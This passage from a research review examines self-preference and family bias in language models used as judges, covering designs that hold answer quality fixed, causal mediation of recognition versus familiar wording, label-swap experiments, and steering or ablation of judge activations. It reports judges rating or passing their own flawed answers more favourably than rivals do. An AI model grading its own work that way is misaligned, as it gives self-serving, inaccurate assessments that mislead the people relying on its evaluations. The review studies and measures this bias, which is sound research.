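| MATH500 | Two of eleven, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B |
| Reading comprehension (QuALITY) | One of three, Llama 4 Scout |
| News summaries | Neither GPT-3.5 Turbo nor GPT-4 |

The mathematics result for Qwen2.5-72B is based on only 20 examples, and the difference varied from +4.9 to +38.8 points depending on which model supplied the reference answers. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, so this design yields the least data on the judges that people are most likely to use. It also doesn't test comparisons where both answers are correct or the judge's answer is better.

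The control also changes the evidence on whether reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges pick their own wrong answers less often if they reason at length before the verdict. When Roytburg and colleagues added step-by-step reasoning, the difference for Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU fell from 23.3 to 9.7 points, but for Qwen2.5-14B on MATH500 it rose from −2.8 to +18.4. Reasoning may make a judge more accurate without reducing its preference for its own mistakes.

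### One answer, several judges

Another way to hold quality constant is to have several judges assess the same answer. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used this design to measure family bias in Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each judge assessed answers from another model in its own family and from models in the other families, but never its own answers.

The obvious calculation compares how a judge treats its own family with how it treats the others. By that measure the Qwen judge favoured its family by 16.0 percentage points and the Yi judge by −0.4. But these figures almost exactly followed the quality of each family's answers (correlation 0.95). Awuni and colleagues instead compared judges on the same family's answers:

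family bias = support from the family's own judge − average support from the other judges

Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges. Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both families had a bias of 7.6 points, compared with 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma. Adding human verdicts as a further control on part of the data did not weaken the effect.

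*The Judge Is Not Impartial* applied the same idea to self-preference in eight recent models. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. The self-preference score is the average rank an answer receives from the other seven models, minus the rank it receives from the model that wrote it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average.

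| Judge | Places gained by own answer | Rivals ranked below own answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.32 | 18.8% |

The last column shows why win rates are a poor guide to self-preference. Qwen3.8-27B ranked its own answers near the bottom, but the other judges ranked them even lower. The effect was smaller in 200 simulated patient consultations, at between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

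Rankings can make a fair judge look biased, because one answer can only move up if another moves down. Suppose Claude Opus 5 wrote the best answer to every question and ranked all the answers fairly, while each of the other judges put its own answer first and Claude's second. Claude's answer would get rank 1 from Claude and rank 2 from every other judge, for a score of +1. Its actual score of 0.97 is therefore compatible with no self-preference. The other judges' self-preference can't explain the two GPT models' gains of two or three places, because a judge that moves only its own answer up pushes any other answer down by at most one place.

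The study still does not control for each judge's standard of quality. If GPT models favour a certain kind of caution in medical advice, they will both write cautious answers and rank them highly. Whether that is a bias depends on whether the caution is good medicine, and the study's review by physicians was still incomplete.

### Two settings without a clear effect

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* removed differences in writing style by having models choose story ingredients, such as characters or events, from the same fixed list of 200. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 ingredients, then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one. Each model still had typical choices, and a simple classifier could identify the right model for about half of the selections.

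Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own selections the most, by 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated them among the best. The researchers adjusted for each judge's severity and the average quality of each model's selections, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar ratings. This left a self-preference of 0.003 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to +0.06.

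That average could hide opposite effects in different judges. An analysis that let the effect differ across all ten judges also found no significant average preference, but the effect varied considerably between judges. This is good evidence that models do not generally favour their own choices, though some individual judges may.

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested whether models resist corrections to their own writing. They collected 85 drafts that broke an instruction, for example to include a certain word or write only in capitals. For each draft, a program confirmed that a small edit would fix the problem without breaking another instruction. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a model from another family judged the same edit in a new conversation.

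Models rejected 15.3% of the valid corrections to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7) shows no sign that models defended their own drafts. When they rejected a correction to their own draft, they nearly always gave a specific objection, for example that the edit spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme.

The comparison holds the draft and the correction constant, but not the strictness of the two models. Author models from all four families rejected between 14% and 18% of corrections, while the comparison models rejected between 9% and 44%, so a strict comparison model could hide an author model's reluctance to accept corrections. Guey and Bougault chose mid-tier models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, because stronger ones rarely break such simple instructions. They did not test revisions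 of style or argument, where a model has more opportunity to prefer its own version.

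## What carries self-preference: authorship, familiar wording or style?

Some judges still favour their own answers after researchers have held quality as equal as they can. Such a judge may recognise the answer as its own, or it may favour familiar wording, a particular style or content that it rates as correct. If the prompt names the author, the judge may also respond to the name. The remedy depends on the cause. Hiding authors' names, for example, would remove the effect of the names but not the effect of familiar wording.

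### Direct and indirect effects

*Mediation analysis* divides an effect according to the routes by which it might arise. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives general definitions and illustrates them with discrimination in hiring. An applicant's sex may affect hiring indirectly, by influencing qualifications. A court wants to know about the direct effect, which is any difference in how the employer would have treated an applicant of the other sex with the same qualifications.

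For self-preference, let A = 1 if the judge wrote the answer and A = 0 if another model did. The mediator M is the judge's perplexity for the answer, which is low when the wording is familiar:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the judge gives to token i after reading the ones before it. Write M(a) for the perplexity an answer would have with author a, and R(a, m) for the score it would get with author a and perplexity m. The total effect (TE), natural direct effect (NDE) and natural indirect effect (NIE) are

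TE = E[R(1, M(1))] − E[R(0, M(0))]

NDE = E[R(1, M(0))] − E[R(0, M(0))]

NIE = E[R(1, M(1))] − E[R(1, M(0))]

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total. Suppose a judge gives average scores as follows.

| | Perplexity typical of other models' text | Perplexity typical of the judge's own text |
|---|---|---|
| Another model's answer | 6.00 | 6.15 |
| The judge's own answer | 6.10 | 6.30 |

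The total effect is 6.30 − 6.00 = 0.30 points. If the judge's own answers had the perplexity of other models' text, the premium would fall to 6.10 − 6.00 = 0.10, which is the natural direct effect. The remaining 0.20 is the indirect effect, so familiar wording accounts for two thirds of the premium.

*Clarifying causal mediation analysis* splits the total this way. Pearl instead defines the indirect effect by keeping the other author and changing only the mediator, which here gives 6.15 − 6.00 = 0.15, or half the premium. The two answers differ because familiar wording raises the judge's score more for its own text than for other text. The share of self-preference attributed to familiarity therefore depends on which definition the researchers used.

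The direct effect of 0.10 also doesn't show that the judge recognises its own work. A judge that isn't shown the author's name can respond only to the text, so the direct effect includes the effects of every property of the text other than perplexity, including style and quality.

### What the split assumes

Ordinary data contain only two cells of the table, 6.00 and 6.30. Estimating the others requires four assumptions, which *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* states in words and *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) states in symbols. In the table, C stands for the recorded features held fixed in the analysis, ⊥ means "is independent of", and a and a* are any two values of authorship.

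| Assumption, once C is fixed | In symbols | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unmeasured influences both authorship and score | R(a, m) ⊥ A given C | One model answers only the easy prompts |
| Nothing unmeasured influences both authorship and perplexity | M(a) ⊥ A given C | One model answers only prompts on common topics |
| Nothing unmeasured influences both perplexity and score | R(a, m) ⊥ M given A and C | Clear answers are more predictable and also better |
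| Authorship changes nothing else that influences both perplexity and score | R(a, m) ⊥ M(a*) given C | The judge's own answers contain more bullet lists |

A tester can rule out confounders of authorship by having every model answer the same prompts. Bullet lists are harder to deal with. Suppose a judge adds half a point for a list, whatever the answer's perplexity. If 80% of its own answers have lists and 20% of other models' answers do, its own answers score 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 points higher. Suppose lists also make answers more predictable. Among answers with the perplexity typical of other models' text, perhaps 40% of the judge's own have lists, compared with 20% of the rest, so the gap is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Comparing only these answers shrinks the gap from 0.30 to 0.10, as in the first example, even though perplexity has no effect on the score.

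Recording which answers have lists would not let researchers identify the natural effects, because the last assumption rules out such features even when they are observed. *Causal mediation analysis* (2021) adds that researchers can judge from subject knowledge whether such assumptions are plausible, but cannot test them with data. They can also calculate how much violations of a given size would change the estimate.

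The *controlled* direct effect, E[R(1, m) − R(0, m)], requires weaker assumptions and fixes perplexity at one value m for all answers. Studies that compare texts of similar perplexity estimate something close to this effect, but they still have to assume that no unmeasured factor, such as clarity, distorts the comparison.

An experiment can avoid some of these assumptions by changing one thing directly. The competing explanations predict different results.

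| Explanation | Change that should alter the preference |
|---|---|
| Recognition | Disguising the author, even if the text stays equally predictable |
| Familiar wording | Making the text less predictable to the judge, whoever wrote it |
| Stated authorship | Putting a different author's name on an unchanged text |
| Taste in style | Changing the formatting or tone, even if the judge knows the author |
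| Shared belief | Changing the answer's conclusion |

### Do judges recognise their own text?

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed that judges prefer their own outputs because they recognise them. They used "recognise" to mean only that a model can tell its outputs from other texts, not that it has any concept of itself. They showed GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of summaries of the same news article, one by the judge and one by another model or a person. They asked the judge in one prompt which summary it had written, and in another which was better. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy.

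The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. After 500 examples, both were more than 90% accurate. Across the fine-tuned models, self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition, even when the training and test articles came from different news datasets.

Fine-tuning probably didn't produce this result by improving the models' summaries. When evaluators compared summaries from before and after fine-tuning, the newer ones got an average preference of 0.46, slightly worse than a tie. (This excludes some runs that badly damaged the model's writing.) Panickssery and colleagues also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary that was longer, had more vowels or was easier to read, and these models fell on the same line.

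That result may have a simpler explanation. All the tasks showed two summaries and asked for "1" or "2". A model that had learned to pick its own summary whatever the question would score 100% on both recognition and self-preference without judging quality. A model that had learned to pick the longer summary might also do so for both questions, and would score 60% on both if its own summary was longer in 60% of pairs. Plotting recognition against self-preference would put these two models on a straight line, even though neither would prefer a text because it recognised it.

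Panickssery and colleagues describe their results as evidence for the causal hypothesis, not proof. They thought proof would need tools for examining a model's internal workings that did not yet exist. They also did not hold the quality of the summaries equal. When Roytburg and colleagues later replaced GPT-4's own losing summaries with other losing summaries, GPT-4's apparent self-preference disappeared on one of the two datasets.

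### Familiar wording

A judge could favour its own text without recognising it, simply by giving higher scores to predictable text. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, investigated this with 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, each with two models' answers and a human vote. They first measured the self-preference of eight judges:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer, given that people did) − P(judge picks the other answer, given that people did)

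GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.520. It agreed with people in 94.5% of the cases where they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% of those where they preferred the other one.

This measure can make a fair judge look biased if the judge's own answers are usually better. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 90 of 100 pairs, and voters pick the worse answer in 10% of pairs. Voters will prefer the other answer in 18 pairs and be wrong in 9 of them. A perfect judge would agree with the voters in only 9 of these 18 pairs but in 81 of the other 82, giving it a bias score of 0.49.

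The perplexity analysis is more informative. Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs by the difference in perplexity between their two answers, then compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the first answer in each group. The voters serve as a control, because they would also favour predictable (low-perplexity) answers if those were better. Four of six open models responded to perplexity more strongly than the voters did, as did several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models tested separately.

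They then compared pairs that contained the judge's own answer with pairs that did not. For the same four models, an answer with a given perplexity advantage won about equally often in both cases. If the judges had favoured text they recognised as their own, their own answers should have won more often, so this is evidence against recognition as the main cause in these models. It is little evidence about GPT-4, because the researchers could not obtain its perplexities. One of the four, an Open Assistant model, also tended to underrate its own answers, so a preference for familiar wording does not always result in self-preference.

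Awuni and colleagues found a similar pattern in family bias. Judges gave tokens in their own family's answers an average log-probability of −0.69 (a perplexity of about 2), compared with −1.38 (about 4) in other answers. In a regression that adjusted for quality, length and general similarity of style, the coefficient for same-family answers was 0.299, or 35% higher odds of support. Adding the judge's log-probabilities to the regression reduced the coefficient to 0.116, or 12% higher odds.

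This 61% reduction is close to the fall from 0.30 to 0.10 in the imaginary examples, and bullet lists could produce it too. The measure of style similarity compared whole texts and did not capture individual features such as lists. Awuni and colleagues therefore call the reduction descriptive, not causal. They also note that coefficients in this kind of regression can change when another predictor is added, even without mediation. Their log-probabilities covered only the first 400 characters of each answer.

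### When perplexity is matched

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studies judges that check answers against a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer either meets or fails. A program can verify the criteria in two of its benchmarks. IFEval has instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench has tests that code must pass. For HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the reference was the majority verdict of five judges.

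They measured how often a judge passed answers that should have failed:

ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (the same share for unrelated models)

GPT-5's ratio on LiveCodeBench was 20.15, where 1 means no self-preference. It got 97% of verdicts right on that benchmark, so the ratio compares rates of a rare mistake. Strong models' bugs are also harder to spot, but GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of four groups of similarly difficult cases. In the easiest group, GPT-5 wrongly passed none of its own answers.

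Pombal and colleagues then calculated the ratio separately for outputs with different properties. They used nine open-weight judges, whose internal probabilities are available, for perplexity and recognition, and all twelve judges for length. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Outputs compared | IFEval | HealthBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter with the lowest perplexity | 0.94 (0.89–1.03) | 1.03 (1.01–1.06) | 1.48 (1.10–2.61) |
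| Own outputs that the judge recognised | 1.16 (1.06–1.29) | 1.01 (0.99–1.03) | 1.88 (1.75–2.02) |
| Own outputs that it did not recognise | 1.09 (0.99–1.21) | 0.78 (0.67–0.94) | 0.72 (0.67–0.78) |
| Shortest quarter of own outputs | 1.07 (0.78–1.44) | 0.96 (0.94–0.99) | 0.90 (0.79–1.11) |
| Longest quarter of own outputs | 1.02 (0.88–1.21) | 1.10 (1.07–1.12) | 5.32 (4.43–6.62) |

Among low-perplexity outputs, self-preference remained clear on LiveCodeBench but was slight on HealthBench and absent on IFEval. Familiar wording is therefore unlikely to fully explain self-preference on code. However, this comparison controls only roughly for familiarity, because a judge's own outputs may still be more predictable than other models' outputs in the same perplexity quarter. The higher-perplexity quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs for reliable estimates.

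The results for recognised code fit the hypothesis of Panickssery and colleagues, but causation could also run the other way. A judge may be more likely to say it wrote a program if the program looks correct to it. It would then claim the program and pass it, without the claim affecting the verdict.

A judge may also repeat the misunderstanding that caused a bug and so miss the bug, even if it doesn't recognise the code or find the wording familiar. The increase with length is hard to interpret because longer programs are harder to check.

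### Changing only the label

In a label experiment, the text stays the same, so its quality, wording and style cannot explain a change in its score. Pearl points out that if employers could not learn an applicant's sex, any remaining preference would have to be indirect. Similarly, when authors' names are hidden from judges, any remaining preference must come from the text.

Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on pairs of summaries. On one of their two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the other model's summary, which was now labeled as the judge's own. The swap made no clear difference on the other dataset or for Llama 2.

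*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* tested labels more thoroughly, using selections of story ingredients from a fixed list. Without labels, judges had shown no general preference for their own selections. For each of ten judges, the researchers paired 40 of its own selections with 40 by other models that it had scored about equally. They then told the judge that a selection was either "your own selection" or by "another language model", whether or not this was true. Average scores on the seven-point scale were as follows.

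| | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Really the judge's own | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Really another model's | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed scores by about 0.43 points, regardless of which model had made the selection. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other model" label. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other model" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them under the "other model" label. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores with either label, but the drop was smaller with the "own" label.

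The researchers had matched the selections on the judge's earlier scores, so the lack of an effect of true authorship is not a separate finding. They argue that familiarity should have made judges prefer their own typical selections in the test without labels. But every selection came from the same set of ready-made sentences, so the task can't show whether familiar wording matters in ordinary text.

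In a second test, the judges scored research proposals after another model had rewritten them all in a similar style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12, so it did not make judges more generous on every criterion.

These experiments test only part of the recognition hypothesis. They show that judges treat a text differently when the prompt labels it as their own. The hypothesis also requires that a judge can identify who wrote an unlabelled text, and that this identification affects its score.

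### Names of models instead of "your own"

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, put the label in a filename, such as "Document_from_Claude.md". GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon rated the writing in four unpublished documents by Popov. Each judge scored every document from 0 to 10, 152 times under each of six filenames.

Naming the judge's own family instead of a rival model changed the score by an average of −0.04 for GPT, −0.10 for Claude and +0.05 for Gemini. The judges did not consistently favor their own family's name. Claude's average change was small, but the effects on individual documents were large.

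| Document | Effect of Claude's name, compared with rivals' names, on Claude's score |
|---|---|
| Answer to an economics exam question | +0.75 |
| Teaching assignment | −0.09 |
| Article about junior chess | −0.49 |
| Extract from a book | −0.56 |

The two studies used different kinds of label, which may explain why their results differ. "Your own selection" directly identifies the judge as the author. A filename with "Claude" in it does so only if the judge associates that name with itself, and it also brings in whatever reputation Claude has in the training data. That reputation may be good for writing in general and poor for economics, or the reverse.

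Popov then ran a second experiment with 90 texts written by models from the same three families, to measure the effects of the text and the label separately. To estimate the effect of the text, Popov removed the label and compared each judge's score for its own family's texts with a prediction based on the judge's strictness and the other judges' scores for those texts.

| Judge | Own family's text, without an author's name | Own family's name instead of a rival's, on own family's text |
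|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 (could be chance) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 |

For GPT and Gemini, the text mattered far more than the name. Both preferred their own text even when it was unlabelled, which recognition, familiarity or style could explain but a filename could not. With only three models, one unusual set of scores could also distort the prediction. For example, if GPT-6.1 Sol gave unusually low scores to Gemini's writing, its score for its own family's texts would look too high by comparison.

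How a label reaches the judge also matters. In the main experiments, the filenames were part of the prompt. In a small follow-up test with the exam answer, Claude's name raised Claude's average score from 3.56 to 4.25 when it appeared in the prompt, but lowered it from 4.77 to 4.49 when the judge opened an uploaded file. The follow-up also used different software, so the upload may not be the only cause.

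### Changing a few words

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, left out labels and changed the text. Their judges compared pairs of answers to multiple-choice reading questions. Each answer consisted of a chosen option and a short reason. Mahbub and Feng focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right. In these cases, judges that identified an answer as their own were more likely to prefer it, with a correlation of 0.63.

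A separate model then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The judges became more likely to choose the correct answer and less likely to recognise their own. These results cover four of the nine judges.

| Judge | Correct choices when its own answer was wrong, before and after | Recognition across all cases, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
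| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

The synonym edits are unlikely to have affected judges mainly by making the answers worse. Mahbub and Feng had 30 people compare the original and edited versions of 500 answers and found no detectable difference in quality. The edits also affected judges much more when the edited answer was their own than when it was another model's.

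It is less clear that self-preference depends on a model recognising its own answers. Mistral-Small rarely recognised its answers even before some words were replaced with synonyms, yet its accuracy improved the most after the change. The recognition and accuracy figures cover different sets of cases, however, so they are not strictly comparable. Replacing a word also tends to make a text less predictable, especially to the model that wrote it. Programs that detect machine-written text use this effect, which inspired the synonym edit. The experiment therefore shows that small changes in wording affect a model's judgements, but not whether this is because the model no longer recognises its answer or because the wording is less familiar.

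An experiment with computer code raises the same doubt about recognition. Another model rewrote the judge's faulty programs in a different style, and the researchers kept only versions that gave the same output in every test. After the rewriting, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy in comparing its own programs with GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct ones rose from 22.7% to 54.5%, but it recognised its own code about as often as before (13.6% and 14.3%). The percentages suggest a sample of only about 22 programs, so the result is tentative.

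### Giving both answers the same style

Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. This increased self-preference, whereas removing the difference in style should have eliminated it if style were the only cause. The judges also became better at identifying which answer was originally theirs.

The researchers conclude that once the styles match, a judge picks the answer it agrees with. A judge that chose option B when it answered the question still prefers B when judging, and it can also infer that the answer with B is its own. This is strong evidence against style or familiar wording as the only cause, since the paraphrase should have made the rival answer more attractive in both respects. But a judge may weaken an argument when paraphrasing it if it thinks the conclusion is wrong, and the human ratings covered the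 synonym swaps, not the paraphrases.

Mahbub and Feng also tested whether a judge's preference for its own style could outweigh its belief about the answer. They paired the wrong option the judge had originally chosen with a reason written by the other model, and the correct option with a reason written by the judge. The three larger judges became more likely to choose the correct option, while the two smaller judges became less likely to. Mahbub and Feng infer that larger models favor their own writing more strongly. However, larger models may also write more convincing reasons, and the experiment did not control for persuasiveness.

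A preference based on shared belief is hard to remove without making a judge less useful, because a judge has to rely on its own view of what is correct. When that view is right, the preference leads it to the right verdict. Overall accuracy includes cases where the judge's own answer was right. The synonym swaps raised it for six of nine judges, by up to 5.4 percentage points, and lowered it by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest.

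Awuni and colleagues suggest that a direct test of familiarity would vary how predictable a text is while holding its quality fixed. A tester could adapt synonym swaps for this by making two versions of each answer, one with synonyms the judge finds likely and one with synonyms it finds unlikely, and keeping only the pairs that people rate as equally good. If the judge scored the predictable versions higher, shared belief could not be the reason, because both versions would reach the same conclusion. The tester could then ask the judge, in a separate conversation, whether it had written each version. If its scores differed between versions but its claims of authorship did not, that would point to familiar wording rather than recognition.

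## Where inside the evaluator does a bias arise?

The tests described so far change what an evaluator reads and record its verdict. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, researchers can also change the model's internal calculations to look for where a bias arises.

### Activations and directions

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers, called an *activation*, for every token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers. Every layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token's numbers separately. Both add their output to the activation. The model calculates its verdict from the last token's activation after the final layer.

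A *direction* is a list v of 4,096 numbers, scaled to length one. The product v · h measures how far an activation h lies along it. If v · h is consistently higher for longer answers, v is a length direction. That doesn't show that length affects the verdict, because a model may represent length without using it. To find out, researchers change the activation and let the model finish its calculation:

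- *Steering* adds a multiple of the direction, giving h + αv.
- *Ablation* removes a component's output or the part of the activation that lies along a direction, giving h − (v · h)v. Fein and colleagues corrected reward models in this way.
- *Patching* replaces the activation with one copied from a run on a different text.

For example, if h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4) and ablation gives (0, 4).

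If editing an activation changes a judge's verdict, that activation can influence the verdict. The experiment needs a control, such as an edit in a random direction, because any large change might disrupt the model. Even with a control, the edit may produce activations that no real text would. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) therefore distinguishes between information that a probe can read from a judge, activations that change its verdict when edited, and information that the judge actually used. Its experiments establish the first two but not the third.

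### From the middle layers to the verdict

To locate the verdict inside 41 open-weight judges, Mukherjee and Sitaram ran each judge on pairs of answers in both orders, then copied activations from one run into the other at ten depths. Copying first changed most verdicts at a median depth of 58% of the way through the network. Applying the model's own output step to an activation did not produce the final verdict until 91%. The middle layers therefore hold information that can decide the verdict, but in a form that only later layers can use. The depths are approximate because the researchers used only 8 to 12 pairs per judge.

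Other inconsistencies arise later in the model. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) examines why a model's judgment can depend on the requested output format. For example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. In five open models, a shared set of components in the middle and later layers contributed to both ratings and yes/no answers. The inconsistency arose in separate components near the end, which converted the result into the requested format.

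### Why attribution misses most of the effect

*Direct attribution*, a common way to find the components responsible for a verdict, calculates how much each component's output adds directly to the final verdict score. It ignores the component's influence on later components. Suppose an attention head in layer 18 raises a judge's preference for the first answer by 1.0, with 0.18 coming directly from the head's output and 0.82 from the changes it causes in later components. Direct attribution would credit the head with only 0.18.

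Mukherjee and Sitaram found that 82% of the biased effect was indirect in this sense. The mediators here are later parts of the network, not properties of the text such as perplexity, so the figure doesn't show which property of an answer caused the bias. It explains why attribution didn't reliably identify causes. The researchers ranked components by attribution and by how much the verdict changed when they removed each one, and the two rankings correlated at only 0.31. Attribution peaked at layer 30 and the causal effect at layer 18.

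A few attention heads account for much of the position bias. Ablating the most influential ones reduced it by 33% to 54%, while ablating random heads reduced it by about 3%. Ablating heads chosen on one benchmark reduced the bias on others by 51%.

The researchers trained a probe to predict answer length from activations, then removed the direction it found. Their measure of length bias, where zero means no bias, went from 0.41 to −0.11, so the edited judges slightly favoured shorter answers.

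There are at least two possible reasons for the overshoot. Length may have had two opposing effects on the verdicts, for example +0.52 through this direction and −0.11 through a penalty for repetition elsewhere in the network. Removing the direction would then leave only the penalty. Alternatively, the direction may also represent qualities that accompany length, such as completeness, so removing it would also remove credit that longer answers deserve. The edit reduced the length bias but did not change the judges' agreement with human labels, so it did not make them more accurate.

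### Directions for seven kinds of bias

Xu and colleagues looked for directions behind seven biases. For each bias, they made a favourable and an unfavourable version of 4,500 benchmark answers.

| Bias | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige | "GPT-4" before the answer | "GPT-2" before the answer |
| Verbosity | A few extra phrases | Shorter wording |
| Bandwagon | A note that most reviewers liked the answer | A note that most did not |
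| Authority | An invented citation | "Citation needed" marks and a note that no source supports the claims |
| Sentiment | Neutral, scholarly wording | Emotional wording |
| Refinement | A note claiming careful revision | A note calling the answer unreviewed AI output |
| Diversity | A note that the author belongs to a well-regarded group | A note that the author is an extremist |

Human raters considered the altered answers about as good as the originals for the six types of alteration that the researchers checked (all but prestige), so a drop in a judge's score is hard to justify by quality. However, the published prompt templates have a slot only for the answer, although the researchers describe a prompt that also includes the question. If the judges never saw the question, they had less substance to assess, and surface cues may have mattered more than usual.

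Xu and colleagues found the directions in three open models using only pairs of original and altered answers whose scores differed by at least two points. They subtracted the original answer's activation from the altered answer's and summarised these differences, for example by their median or main axis of variation. They also trained classifiers to separate the two groups of activations. A single direction is a simplification, because in Llama-3.1-8B the main axis captured 39% to 47% of the variation for each bias they analysed, while five axes captured 83% to 89%.

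Steering the evaluator by adding a direction to its activations on unaltered answers lowered their scores, much as the unfavourable text did. Subtracting the direction from its activations on altered answers closed about half of the gap to the original scores, even for answers that were not used to define the direction.

### Does a direction cover a bias left out of its construction?

In the closest test, a control, Xu and colleagues steered with the direction of a different bias. The table shows how far the distribution of scores shifted, in points on the ten-point scale.

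| Unfavourable version | Random direction | Directions of other biases (average) | Its own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon | 0.31 | 1.38 | 3.43 |
| Diversity | 0.28 | 1.04 | 2.65 |
| Authority | 0.21 | 0.71 | 1.62 |
| Refinement | 0.18 | 0.51 | 1.13 |

Steering along another bias's direction had 39% to 45% of the effect of steering along the bias's own direction, and clearly more effect than steering along a random one. Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases' representations are partly shared and partly specific to each type. The comparison slightly favours a bias's own direction, because they tuned the steering strength for that direction.

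But in the published examples of all four biases, the unfavourable version adds a note in square brackets that discredits the answer. The shared part could represent such notes rather than bias in general. The control did not include length or tone, so it provides little evidence on whether a direction found from bracketed notes would also cover verbosity or style bias.

Xu and colleagues also used projections onto the bias directions to predict which altered answers would lose at least one point. They tested the predictor on three benchmarks left out of its training, though the training had covered the same kinds of bias. It reached an AUC of 0.82, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen answer that lost at least one point as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that didn't. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a language model given only the text reached 0.62.

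### Steering against self-preference

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to steer a judge away from self-preference. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, compared its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's. The majority vote of three models from other families served as the gold label. When Llama chose its own summary, the choice counted as justified if it matched the gold label and as unjustified otherwise.

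One kind of steering vector was the average activation for unbiased choices minus the average for biased ones. Another was adjusted step by step until the judge chose the rival's summary in the training examples. Each kind was built both with the authors hidden and with the authors named. The table compares these vectors with fine-tuning on the gold labels, showing the percentage of verdicts each method changed. An ideal correction would change 100% in the first column and none in the others.

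| Method | Unjustified votes for itself | Justified votes for itself | Correct votes for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Averaged vector, authors named | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimised vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Optimised vector, authors named | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

A judge that always voted against itself would score 100%, 100% and 0%, and the averaged vectors come close to that. Suppose Llama votes for itself in 100 comparisons, and 70 of those votes are justified. With authors hidden, the averaged vector would correct about 29 of the 30 unjustified votes but overturn about 61 of the 70 justified ones, so the number of correct verdicts would fall from 70 to 38. Fine-tuning would correct only about 15 unjustified votes but overturn only about 8 justified ones, raising the number of correct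 verdicts to 77.

The 97% also depends on the gold labels. When people checked these labels, they agreed with 84.7% of them for votes labeled justified but only 43.8% for votes labeled unjustified. Many of the "corrections" therefore moved the judge away from the summary people preferred.

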